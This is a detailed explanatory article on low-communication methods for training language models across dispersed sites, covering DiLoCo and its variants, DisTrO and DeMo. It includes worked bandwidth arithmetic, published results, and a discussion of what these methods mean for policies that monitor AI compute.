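# Training AI models across many small, dispersed sites with little communication

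## Why large models are usually trained in one place

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the program predicts text well, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used around 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. Developers normally put all the chips for such a run in one data centre, or in a few buildings near each other, because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds.

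Since 2023, researchers have published training methods that need far less communication. These low-communication methods, of which DiLoCo is the best known, have let small groups train models of around ten billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. This has drawn attention from people who work on AI policy. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind training in large data centres. The proposals rely on this assumption because a few very large sites are easier to track than thousands of small ones.

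### What a training run does

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a free manual on training with GPU clusters, divides each training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they calculate which way and how far to adjust each parameter to improve those predictions. The resulting list of small corrections, one per parameter, is the gradient. An optimizer, a rule that also takes recent gradients into account, then applies the corrections before the next batch begins.

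Batches are large, typically 4 to 60 million tokens, because a gradient computed from little text is noisy. Meta trained the first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 350,000 steps.

The cost of all this follows from a simple count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the training compute of a run is the total number of FLOP spent on it. In the forward pass each parameter costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass costs four, because the chips have to compute two sets of derivatives: one for the parameters themselves, and one for the inputs of each layer, which the layer before it needs. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, adds these up into the standard rule:

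training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out attention, whose share of the compute is small unless the texts are very long. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No chip runs at peak speed throughout training, and the share of peak speed that goes into training is called utilization. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* calculates that a cluster of 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips would finish the job in about 44 days at 40% utilization. A single chip would need more than a thousand years, so the work has to be split across many chips.

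### Splitting the batch and averaging the gradients

The simplest way to split training across chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. Because the shares differ, the gradients differ. The replicas therefore average their gradients before updating, in an operation called an all-reduce. In a common version, the machines form a ring and pass partial sums from neighbour to neighbour until each piece of the gradient has been fully summed on one machine. They then pass the totals around the ring until every machine has all of them. Every replica applies the same update, so they all remain identical.

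Ordinary data parallelism produces the same result, apart from rounding, as one giant machine processing the whole batch, so it doesn't reduce model quality. But at every step, it has to send one number for each of the model's parameters across the network.

Other ways to split a training run need even more communication than data parallelism, and some are unavoidable for large models. The *Playbook* estimates that training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 GB, twice what an Nvidia H100 chip holds. Each replica must therefore be split across several chips. Tensor parallelism, which needs the most communication, has those chips exchange results after every one or two matrix multiplications, many times within a single step. Engineers keep that traffic on the fastest links they have, inside one building. Data parallelism needs only one exchange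 per step, so it is the natural candidate for long distances.

### Bandwidth, latency and a worked example

The time it takes to send data between sites depends on the network link's bandwidth and latency. Bandwidth is the number of bits the link carries per second. Latency is the delay before a message, however short, starts to arrive. More or better cables can increase bandwidth, but latency over long distances can't be reduced much, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometre of glass fibre.

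Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters is trained on 100 TPU v5p chips, half of them in one town and half in another. Stored as 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), one gradient is 20 GB, or 160 billion bits. Sending it over a decent household connection of 100 megabits per second takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. Sending a gradient once per step would take about five years over a run of 100,000 steps.

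With batches of 4 million tokens, each step takes 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the hundred chips at 40% utilization complete in about 13 seconds. They would then wait 27 minutes for the all-reduce, and utilization would fall below 1%. If the same chips were in one cluster, the all-reduce would take roughly a fifth of a second at the link speeds that How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training* gives for this hardware. Latency matters little because it adds only a few hundredths of a second to the 27 minutes.

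The five-year figure is also a lower bound. An all-reduce has two halves, summing and distributing, so when many sites take part, each sends close to 40 GB per step.

Processing more text per exchange reduces the share of time the chips sit idle. A smaller model doesn't, because it shortens the transfer and the arithmetic in the same proportion. Extra chips make the imbalance worse, since they finish the 13 seconds of work sooner and then wait just as long. According to the textbook, data parallelism keeps the chips busy only if the number of tokens per chip in each batch exceeds the ratio of the chip's speed to its network bandwidth. For the two towns, that would mean batches of around 490 million tokens. But past a certain point, which researchers call the critical batch size, a bigger batch hardly improves the gradient. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from the end of 2024, used batches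 of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of 490 million, a run on 400 billion tokens would consist of only about 800 corrections, far too few to make sensible use of the text.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its 14.8 trillion training tokens make about 235,000 updates. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second and 32-bit gradients that each participant must both send and receive. Under those assumptions, each update for a model of this size takes about 8 days and the whole run takes about 5,000 years. Under the assumptions of the two-town example (16 bits, one direction, 100 megabits per second), the run still takes about 800 years. Sites on ordinary connections therefore can't train a large model by the ordinary method, which is why researchers developed DiLoCo and related methods.

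### Three kinds of dispersal

People use "distributed" and "decentralized" training to mean several quite different things. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that policy debates often confuse two of them: a company coordinating a run centrally across its own distant data centres, and a community pooling machines over the internet with no central coordinator. The worrying case for governments falls between these two, with a single hidden operator linking several modest sites.

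Companies already train single models across several of their own data centres. Google DeepMind did this with its first Gemini model, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. In the same article, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis puts Microsoft's deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres at more than $10 billion. Companies use several sites to get enough electricity, since few places on the American grid can supply several gigawatts to one customer, while many have a few hundred megawatts to spare.

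Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes a design for a 10-gigawatt training run, a hundred times larger than any up to then. It places data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days, processing a batch about every 4.8 seconds. Epoch wanted exchanging gradients to add no more than 5% to that time, or about a quarter of a second per step. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. To send the gradients in the time that remains, each link must carry 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) per second.

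The design just fits, at about 220 milliseconds per exchange, under the deliberately pessimistic assumption that computing and sending never overlap. Epoch estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. It still expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and each new site needs its own permits.

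Distance itself is not much of an obstacle. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data centre, then again with half the GPUs in Chicago and half about 1,000 km away in Ashburn, Virginia. A message took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back. The software summed gradients within each site first, then sent only the combined result between cities, in chunks, while the GPUs kept computing. The split system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, with utilization of 49% compared with 51%. This is a vendor's report on its own product, but the result is in line with Epoch's calculation.

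Neither result is encouraging for small sites. The smallest data centre in Epoch's plan would draw 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 GPUs. Each link would have 60 million times the bandwidth of the household line in the two-town example and 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a cable across the Atlantic. Epoch says explicitly that the plan would not work over the internet. Even a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection could exchange gradients within a second only for models of up to about 560 million parameters.

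Size is a weaker reason to discount the NVIDIA test, because 1,536 GPUs is not a giant site. A stronger reason is that the link between its two sites was probably fast. NVIDIA doesn't give the bandwidth, but both sites belonged to Oracle's commercial cloud, and at 100 megabits per second a single exchange of 16-bit gradients for a 340-billion-parameter model would have taken 15 hours. The test also used only two sites, so it doesn't show what happens with ten or twenty.

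Startups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have publicly trained models of around 10 billion parameters on volunteers' GPUs on different continents, connected at typical internet speeds. Besides slow connections, these projects have to deal with different types of machines that join and leave during the run, and the organisers need a way to check the work of strangers. Epoch thinks good engineering can handle the mixed machines and the trust problem, and considers bandwidth the more serious difficulty.

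A hidden operator would have some of the advantages of a company and some of the handicaps of a volunteer network. It could buy matching chips and would have no strangers to check, but it could hardly lay private fibre across several states or advertise for contributors. Corporate results therefore overstate how good its network would be, while volunteer results probably underestimate how well it would do in other respects.

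*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100 chips and might use 20 data centres with 5,000 each. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this kind of distributed training among the main ways someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, but notes that the total compute would still have to be large. Kryś and colleagues make the same point. Low-communication methods allow the chips to be spread out but don't reduce the number a run needs.

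Under the ordinary method, anyone who wanted to train a large model in defiance of governments would need one large site. That site would have to be in a haven, a territory where no government is able or willing to stop an illicit computing operation. If several modest sites in ordinary countries could train such a model over ordinary connections, the operator would not need a haven, and governments that watched only for large data centres in weakly governed places would miss them.

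## How DiLoCo trains apart and synchronizes rarely

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, is a way of training one language model at several sites that exchange data only once every few hundred steps. Between exchanges, each site trains its own copy of the model. The sites then average their changes, and all of them resume training from the result. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the method in *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's main experiment, eight copies produced a slightly better model than ordinary data parallelism while communicating 500 times less. That model was tiny, though, and tests on larger ones have given more mixed results.

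### One round of training

All replicas start from the same shared parameters, written θ, and each has its own portion of the training text. A round then has five stages:

1. Each replica copies the shared parameters, so that θᵢ = θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps. At every step it draws a batch from its own text, computes a gradient and updates θᵢ with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. It sends nothing to the other sites.
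3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the parameters it started with and those it ended with: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
4. The k replicas average their pseudo-gradients over the network: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. An outer optimizer treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and updates the shared parameters. This is the outer step:

v ← 0.9 × v + Δ

θ ← θ − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v)

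The next round starts from the new θ. Here v is the momentum, a running sum of pseudo-gradients in which older ones count for less and less. This way of using v is called Nesterov momentum.

Suppose one parameter starts the first round at 2.00, and two replicas move it to 1.90 and 1.96. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, and their average is 0.07. Plain averaging would set the parameter to 1.93. The outer optimizer instead subtracts 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07), or about 0.093, and sets it to 1.907. If the replicas keep moving the parameter in the same direction in later rounds, v builds up and the outer steps grow, up to seven times Δ. Douillard and colleagues also tried plain averaging and Adam (a close relative of AdamW) as the outer optimizer, and both did clearly worse.

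Only the fourth stage uses the network between sites. For each parameter, AdamW keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and these stay at the site. Sending them too would triple the traffic, and Douillard and colleagues found that doing so brought no significant improvement.

The two towns in the earlier example are training a 10-billion-parameter model for 100,000 steps over a link of 100 megabits per second. Each town now takes its inner steps on half of the old batch. With H = 500, the towns exchange data 200 times instead of 100,000. Each exchange still takes 27 minutes, because a pseudo-gradient has one number per parameter, just as a gradient does. All 200 exchanges take 3.7 days, compared with five years for the exchanges in the ordinary method. The arithmetic takes about 15 days with either method. The chips would alternate between computing for nearly two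 hours and waiting for 27 minutes, so they would spend about 80% of the run computing.

### Local SGD and federated averaging

Researchers were combining separately trained copies of a model as early as the 1990s. The simplest version is local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training rule, which subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. In local SGD, each machine follows this rule alone for a number of steps, and then all the machines average their parameters. In 2017, McMahan and colleagues used the same scheme, which they called federated averaging, to train models on mobile phones without collecting the users' data. In 2021, Reddi and colleagues replaced the plain average with a second optimizer, which gave the two-level structure that DiLoCo uses.

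The older methods are special cases of the five stages above. If the outer optimizer just subtracts Δ, the new θ is the average of the replicas' parameters, and DiLoCo becomes federated averaging. If H is 1 and the inner optimizer is plain SGD, DiLoCo becomes ordinary data parallelism.

Most earlier work averaged weights at least once every 20 steps, usually with small networks. A 2021 study of image classifiers by Ortiz and colleagues concluded that local SGD had problems at scale. Douillard and colleagues found that it worked on language models with AdamW for the inner steps, Nesterov momentum for the outer steps, and hundreds of inner steps between outer ones.

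### Why averaging works, and why replicas drift

Averaging two networks trained from different random parameters usually produces a useless model, because each network stores the same skill in different places. But separately fine-tuned copies of one trained model can often be averaged into a model as good as either, according to research on linear mode connectivity, which examines the models that lie on a straight line between two sets of parameters. DiLoCo relies on this in every round, since the replicas start from the same parameters and have only H steps to move apart. A trained starting point helps but isn't necessary. When Douillard and colleagues began from shared random parameters instead, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) worsened by only about 0.1.

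Averaging also reduces noise. A replica's movement in a round reflects both patterns found in all the text and the particular batches it drew. The common part survives averaging, while the rest largely cancels. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later version of DiLoCo, found that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas are almost at right angles to each other in most of the model. The average of M such vectors of equal length is only 1/√M as long as each one, or about 35% for eight replicas. So most of a replica's movement in one round is specific to that replica. This probably helps explain why momentum matters so much, since the small part that the replicas share accumulates from round to round while the noise doesn't.

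The longer the replicas train alone, the further apart they drift. Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, give a bound for a simplified case in which both optimizers are plain SGD:

average squared distance between two replicas ≤ 2 × η² × σ² × H

Here η is the inner learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and σ² is the variance of the gradients due to noise. Roughly, each replica takes a random walk around a common path. Each inner step adds an independent error with variance η²σ², and these variances add up over H steps. The factor of 2 accounts for the errors of both replicas. The squared distance between them therefore grows in proportion to H, and the distance grows with the square root of H.

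Real training with AdamW seems to follow the same square-root rule. Koneputugodage and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on eight replicas and measured how far the replicas strayed from their average. The largest distance was 2.3 times as large at H = 500 as at H = 100, and 3.1 times as large at H = 1,000. The rule predicts 2.2 and 3.2.

Model quality fell much more than one might expect from these distances. The usual measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 15 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. After 10 billion tokens, ordinary training reached a perplexity of 17.5, while DiLoCo reached 18.7 with H = 100, 22.7 with H = 500 and 28.2 with H = 1,000.

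Besides drift, the small number of outer updates probably contributed. The whole run had about 19,000 steps, so with H = 1,000 the outer optimizer made only 19 updates. Douillard and colleagues trained for much longer, starting from a 150-million-parameter model that had already been trained for 24,000 ordinary steps, and their perplexity was only 2.9% higher with H = 1,000 than with H = 50.

It is less clear whether larger models tolerate long separation better or worse. Douillard and colleagues expected them to do better, because their parameters would interfere less when averaged. Koneputugodage and colleagues found the opposite. Raising H to 1,000 hardly hurt a model with 160 million parameters but clearly hurt one with 600 million. Their runs were short, so this doesn't settle what happens over a full-length run, but it suggests that an H that works on a small model may not work on a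 large one.

### The first tests, in 2023 and 2024

For their main result, Douillard and colleagues trained the 150-million-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web text. After the 24,000 ordinary steps, eight replicas trained for 128 rounds of 500 inner steps each. DiLoCo ended at a perplexity of 15.02. An ordinary run that used the same amount of text and compute, in batches eight times as large, ended at 15.30.

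A third run used the compute for eight times as many updates, one after another, with the small batch. It took eight times as long and reached a perplexity of 14.72. DiLoCo therefore saved time but used compute less efficiently, as Douillard and colleagues acknowledge. Eight replicas working in parallel act like a very large batch, with the same diminishing returns.

DiLoCo still worked well when replicas trained on different kinds of text or missed exchanges. The final model was about as good when each replica received a different cluster of similar text as when the text was split at random. When replicas randomly missed half of all exchanges, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Using 64 replicas instead of eight took eight times as much compute but barely improved perplexity, which reached 14.96.

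All of this work took place at Google, on models of at most 400 million parameters. The first public replication came from Prime Intellect, which later used the method to train its 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) repeated the main experiment from randomly initialized weights and then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The table gives final perplexities. The runs differ in architecture and length, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

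| Test | Replicas | H | One replica alone | Ordinary training, same compute as DiLoCo | DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues, 150 million parameters | 8 | 500 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 15.02 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, 150 million parameters | 8 | 500 | 16.17 | 13.68 | 13.73 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, 1.1 billion parameters | 4 | 125 | 11.85 | 10.52 | 10.76 |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, 1.1 billion parameters | 4 | 500 | 11.85 | 10.52 | 11.14 |

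In the replication, DiLoCo performed almost as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less, but it lost the small advantage it had shown in the original experiments. With the 1.1-billion-parameter model, it came close to ordinary training only when the replicas synchronized every 125 steps.

Jaghouar and colleagues then trained the larger model across four sites, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, each with eight H100 chips. They rented the machines from four different cloud companies, with connections between sites that carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. The sites alternated between computing for about 67.5 minutes and exchanging pseudo-gradients for about 5 minutes. Exchanges took up 6.9% of the time, and the faster sites spent a little more time waiting for the slower ones. They put compute utilization at 90–95%, meaning the share of time the chips spend computing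 instead of waiting. This is much easier to keep high than the share of peak speed the chips reach.

The intercontinental run, however, used H = 500, the setting that gave a perplexity 6% worse than ordinary training in the table. With H = 125, the sites would have computed for about 17 minutes between 5-minute exchanges, so the chips would have been computing only about 77% of the time.

Jaghouar and colleagues found that eight replicas matched ordinary training only at the end of 88,000 steps. If the run stopped after 44,000, eight replicas did significantly worse, and four made better use of the compute. More replicas gave a better final model but, unlike ordinary data parallelism, didn't speed up early training. They conclude that DiLoCo works well with two or four replicas and that larger numbers need more research. Later work on scaling laws measured this loss of efficiency more systematically.

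For the two towns, the relevant measure is how much text a replica processes between exchanges, which depends on batch size as well as H. In the 150-million-parameter tests, each replica processed about 260 million tokens in 500 steps. In the 1.1-billion-parameter test, the batches were four times larger, so 500 steps came to about a billion tokens. Each town, at 2 million tokens per step, would also process a billion tokens in a 500-step round. If the towns chose H = 125 to be safe, they would need 800 exchanges. At 27 minutes each, these would take almost 15 days and roughly double the length of the run.

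### Streaming DiLoCo

The original method leaves the network link idle for an hour or two, then sends the whole model over it while every chip waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduced three changes to the method.

The first was to divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronize them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, the replicas synchronize the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and 300 and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 inner steps between exchanges. The total data sent doesn't change, but the link carries it in smaller pieces. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak load falls by a factor of eight.

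The second change lets the replicas keep training while a fragment is in transit. A replica sends its pseudo-gradient for the fragment, takes τ more inner steps and only then applies the result. By that time its own copy of the fragment has moved on, so it blends the two versions:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × synchronized version

With α = 0.5, this is a simple average. The synchronized version is slightly out of date when it arrives, but a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the error that training minimizes) by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend a delay of no more than 5 steps, because longer delays save little additional time.

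The third change was to send each number in 4 bits, one for the sign and three for its size to the nearest power of two. The replicas add up the received numbers in 32 bits, so rounding errors don't accumulate. Across their tests, the researchers found no loss of quality from the lower precision.

The paper tested the complete method by training a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with H = 100. Streaming DiLoCo and ordinary data parallelism reached the same loss, 2.45, but Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes instead of 4,418, or 400 times less. Synchronizing less often accounts for a factor of 100, and the shorter numbers account for the remaining factor of 4. The paper estimates that on a link of 1 gigabit per second, the ordinary run would take 1,097 hours and the streaming run 8.75, compared with 6.75 on an infinitely fast network.

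These changes remove most of the two towns' difficulty with H = 125. The 10-billion-parameter model is 5 GB in 4-bit numbers. If the towns divide it into eight fragments, each fragment takes 50 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, less than the roughly 65 seconds that five inner steps take. The towns need to send a fragment only about every three minutes. On paper, they could synchronize four times as often as with H = 500, with almost no waiting, on an ordinary household connection.

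The main experiments used only two replicas, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. The paper's estimates for larger models come from a simulation of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. In the simulation, DiLoCo needed links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second to keep chips computing 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The required bandwidth hardly rises with model size, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time to send data.

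### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all replicas to keep in step, so if one site breaks down or runs slowly, the others wait for it. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement.

The replicas no longer exchange data directly. A central program, the syncer, holds the shared parameters and runs on ordinary processors. Each replica trains without pausing and reports its progress to the syncer. When a fragment is due, the syncer collects it from whichever replicas are available, even if there is only one. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for others, a pause called a grace window. It then takes the outer step and sends the updated fragment to the replicas, which replace their own version with it.

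Fast replicas will have processed more text since the last exchange than slow ones, so the syncer gives each replica a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A replica that is offline gets a weight of zero. When it returns after a long absence, it copies the current parameters and optimizer state from a healthy replica, stores the updates that arrive during the copying, and applies them before it rejoins.

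Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the grace window by training a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's TPU chips, whose speeds differed by 18% or more. When the syncer waited for all eight replicas, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it waited for only one, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score on text benchmarks fell from 54.4 to 51.4. With the grace window, the chips stayed busy and the score was 55.3.

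For the failure tests, the team assumed that each chip fails about once a year, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips would have a failure every 26 seconds. They simulated these failures while training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using about a thousand real chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo and eight replicas, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful training. With ordinary data parallelism, it spent 58% if it could drop broken groups of chips and continue without them, and 27% if it couldn't. The final models were about equally good, with average text scores of 69.8 and 69.7. The 58% is the fairer comparison, since Google already uses the more flexible kind of data parallelism, but Google compared the 88% with the 27% in its public announcement.

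Small networks would gain much less from this. In the simulation, ordinary training with the flexible method already reached 88% with 150,000 chips, and failures would be rarer still with a few thousand. A group of small sites would benefit mostly when a whole site failed. If one of eight equal sites lost power or its connection, the run would continue with seven-eighths of its computing power. The sites could also use chips of different ages, and new sites could join partway through. However, if the syncer failed, the operator might have to restart from a saved copy.

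*Decoupled DiLoCo*, the public announcement by Douillard (2026), describes the run most relevant to dispersed training. Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. According to Douillard, existing internet connections between data centres can supply this bandwidth. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization.

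The announcement doesn't include the number of chips, the amount of text or the model's benchmark scores. The run is good evidence that the system works over long distances at this bandwidth, but it can't show how much extra compute spreading the training across sites required. The links were also 20 to 50 times faster than the household line between the two towns.

### Factored Gossip DiLoCo

Pluralis Research, a company that works on training over the public internet, has addressed a different weakness, the exact averaging in stage four. An all-reduce can go no faster than its slowest link, and if one link fails partway through, the sites may have to start the exchange again. Koneputugodage and colleagues replace it with gossip, in which each site averages with only some of the others, so a failed connection makes the averaging less complete but doesn't stop it. If the sites form random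 pairs and each pair averages its values, the squared distance from the true average falls by about half.

In this method, replicas exchange data twice per round. During the inner steps, they average the parameters they started the round with, in the background. At the end of the round, they mix their new pseudo-gradients and have to wait for that exchange to finish. Each replica then applies its mixed pseudo-gradient to the averaged parameters. Replicas therefore start the next round from slightly different points, but the background averaging keeps the differences from building up.

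The researchers can choose how thorough each of the two exchanges is. They describe it with a number ρ, which is 0 for a perfect average, 1 for no mixing and about ½ for random pairs. In their simplified analysis, the bound on the squared distance between replicas is that of ordinary DiLoCo multiplied by

F = 1 + ρ₂ / (1 − ρ₁)

where ρ₁ belongs to the background exchange and ρ₂ to the one at the end of the round. If the background exchange is complete and the replicas skip the second one, F is 2. The squared distance can then be twice as large as in DiLoCo, and in return the chips never have to wait, provided that the link can finish the background exchange in time. If there is no background exchange and the second one is incomplete, the formula has no upper limit and the replicas can drift apart indefinitely.

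Koneputugodage and colleagues tested this on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas, one A100 chip each, and H = 100. After 30 billion tokens, perplexity was 14.85 with ordinary training, 15.52 with DiLoCo, 15.91 with background averaging alone, and 15.60 with both background averaging and the exchange in pairs. In a simulated network at 200 megabits per second, chips spent 53% of their time computing with DiLoCo, 100% with background averaging alone, and 66% with both exchanges. On that network, training on a trillion tokens would take 29 weeks with DiLoCo and 16 with background averaging alone.

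The benefit depends on link speed. At 100 megabits per second, the background exchange takes longer than 100 inner steps, and the version with both exchanges keeps the chips computing only 36% of the time, the same as DiLoCo. At that speed, the chips avoid waiting only if the replicas take about 180 steps per round and skip the second exchange.

Approximate averaging also gets worse as sites are added. With 16 replicas and the same total batch, DiLoCo had a perplexity of 19.99 after 10 billion tokens, compared with 17.22 for ordinary training. The version with both exchanges had 20.70, and a version that used only random pairs had 22.24. An operator with many small sites would therefore give up more quality for the time saved than one with a few larger sites.

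## DisTrO and other ways to shrink each exchange

DiLoCo saves bandwidth by making exchanges rare, but each exchange still includes a number for every parameter in the model. Sites can also send less each time by rounding the numbers more coarsely, leaving most of them out, or both. The best-known method of this kind is DisTrO, which Nous Research announced in August 2024, claiming that it cut traffic by a factor of 857. Later tests have supported the general idea, though with smaller savings or some loss of quality.

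### Quantization, sparsification and error feedback

Quantization means storing each number in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes a message four times smaller. The saving from 16 bits can't exceed a factor of 16, because each number needs at least one bit. A 2-bit number can take only four values, so the sender includes a short table that gives the actual number each value stands for.

Sparsification means sending only some of the numbers, usually the largest (top-k) but sometimes a random selection (random-k). The sender must also send each number's position. In a block of 4,096 entries, a position takes 12 bits, six times as many as a 2-bit value.

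Both methods lose information. With error feedback, the sender stores the difference between the update it computed and the update it sent, and adds that difference to the next update. Suppose a site has a model with six parameters. At each exchange it sends the two largest entries of its update, rounded to −0.45, −0.15, 0.15 or 0.45.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: new update | 0.50 | −0.03 | 0.08 | −0.40 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
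| Sent | 0.45 | | | −0.45 | | |
| Stored | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Round 2: new update | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.30 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| New plus stored | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.17 | −0.25 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Sent | | | 0.15 | −0.15 | | |
| Stored | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The store lets the two small corrections to entry 3 add up to 0.17, which is large enough for the site to send. Without it, the site would have sent entries 1 and 4 again in the second round. The corrections to entry 6 cancel out, so the site never sends them. Each message contains two 2-bit values and two 3-bit positions, or 10 bits in total, compared with 192 bits for six 32-bit numbers.

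### What the DisTrO report claimed

DisTrO stands for Distributed Training Over-the-Internet. In *A Preliminary Report on DisTrO*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) used it to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 105 billion tokens. They used 32 H100 chips, each with a full copy of the model. Unlike DiLoCo replicas, the chips exchanged data at each of the 25,000 steps. Each chip received 86.8 MB per step, compared with 74.4 GB in an ordinary run. The DisTrO model ended with a lower loss than the ordinary run, 2.37 instead of 2.45, and did better on five of six benchmarks.

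Outsiders couldn't check the result, because the report didn't explain the method. The researchers wrote that they didn't fully understand why it worked. In the abstract, they claimed a reduction of four to five orders of magnitude, but they had measured a factor of 857, which is slightly less than three. The description of Nous Research's *DisTrO* code repository later gave three to four. Peng and colleagues mentioned a factor of 10,000 only for fine-tuning, but VentureBeat, in *Nous Research is training an AI model using machines distributed across the internet*, reported it as a figure for pretraining.

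The factor of 857 also depends on an inefficient baseline. One gradient for this model is 2.4 GB, and 74.4 GB is 31 times that, so the baseline is every chip downloading a full gradient from each of the other 31. In a ring all-reduce, each chip would receive less than 5 GB, about 54 times what it receives with DisTrO. The factor of 857 does fairly describe how much a single chip's message shrank, from 2.4 GB to 2.8 MB.

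Peng and colleagues calculated that the exchange would take 6.9 seconds per step on a home connection with a download speed of 100 megabits per second. The steps in their own run took about 2.9 seconds, so H100s on such connections would have spent about 70% of the time waiting.

### How DeMo works

A few months later, Nous published an optimizer called DeMo, short for Decoupled Momentum, which it describes as the original idea behind DisTrO. Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma (2024), in *DeMo*, started from SGD with momentum. In ordinary training, the replicas average their gradients first, so the momentum is the same everywhere. In DeMo, each replica has its own momentum and shares only the strongest parts of it. A step works as follows:

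1. Each replica computes a gradient g from its own text and adds it to its momentum: m ← 0.999 × m + g.
2. It divides m into blocks, for example of 64 × 64 numbers, and applies a discrete cosine transform to each block.
3. It picks the k largest components of each block and sends their positions and sizes to the other replicas.
4. It subtracts those components from its momentum and keeps the rest.
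5. Every replica combines the components from all replicas, averaging those that several have sent, and reverses the transform. All of them get the same update, Q.
6. Each replica moves every parameter by a fixed distance in the direction given by the sign of Q: θ ← θ − η × sign(Q).

The discrete cosine transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat line to a rapid zigzag. For example, it turns the list (4, 3, 2, 1) into the components (5.00, 2.23, 0.00, 0.16). If a replica sends only the first two components, the others can reconstruct (3.96, 3.10, 1.90, 1.04). If it sent the two largest original numbers instead, they would get (4, 3, 0, 0). The transform works well when neighbouring numbers are similar, which is why the JPEG format uses it for photographs. The wave patterns are the same at every site, so no site has to send them.

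Peng and colleagues use "fast-moving" to describe the components they share, which are the strongest components of the momentum, whatever their frequency. The weaker ones stay in the momentum until they have grown large enough to send. Because the momentum holds these unsent components, DeMo gets error feedback without a separate store.

The design relies on three conjectures. Peng and colleagues had no proof of them and wrote that "a large leap of faith was needed". The first is that neighbouring entries of the momentum are related, so a few waves capture most of it. The second is that strong components should take effect immediately, while weak and noisy ones benefit from averaging over many steps. The third is that weak components still matter for the final model, so the optimizer shouldn't discard them.

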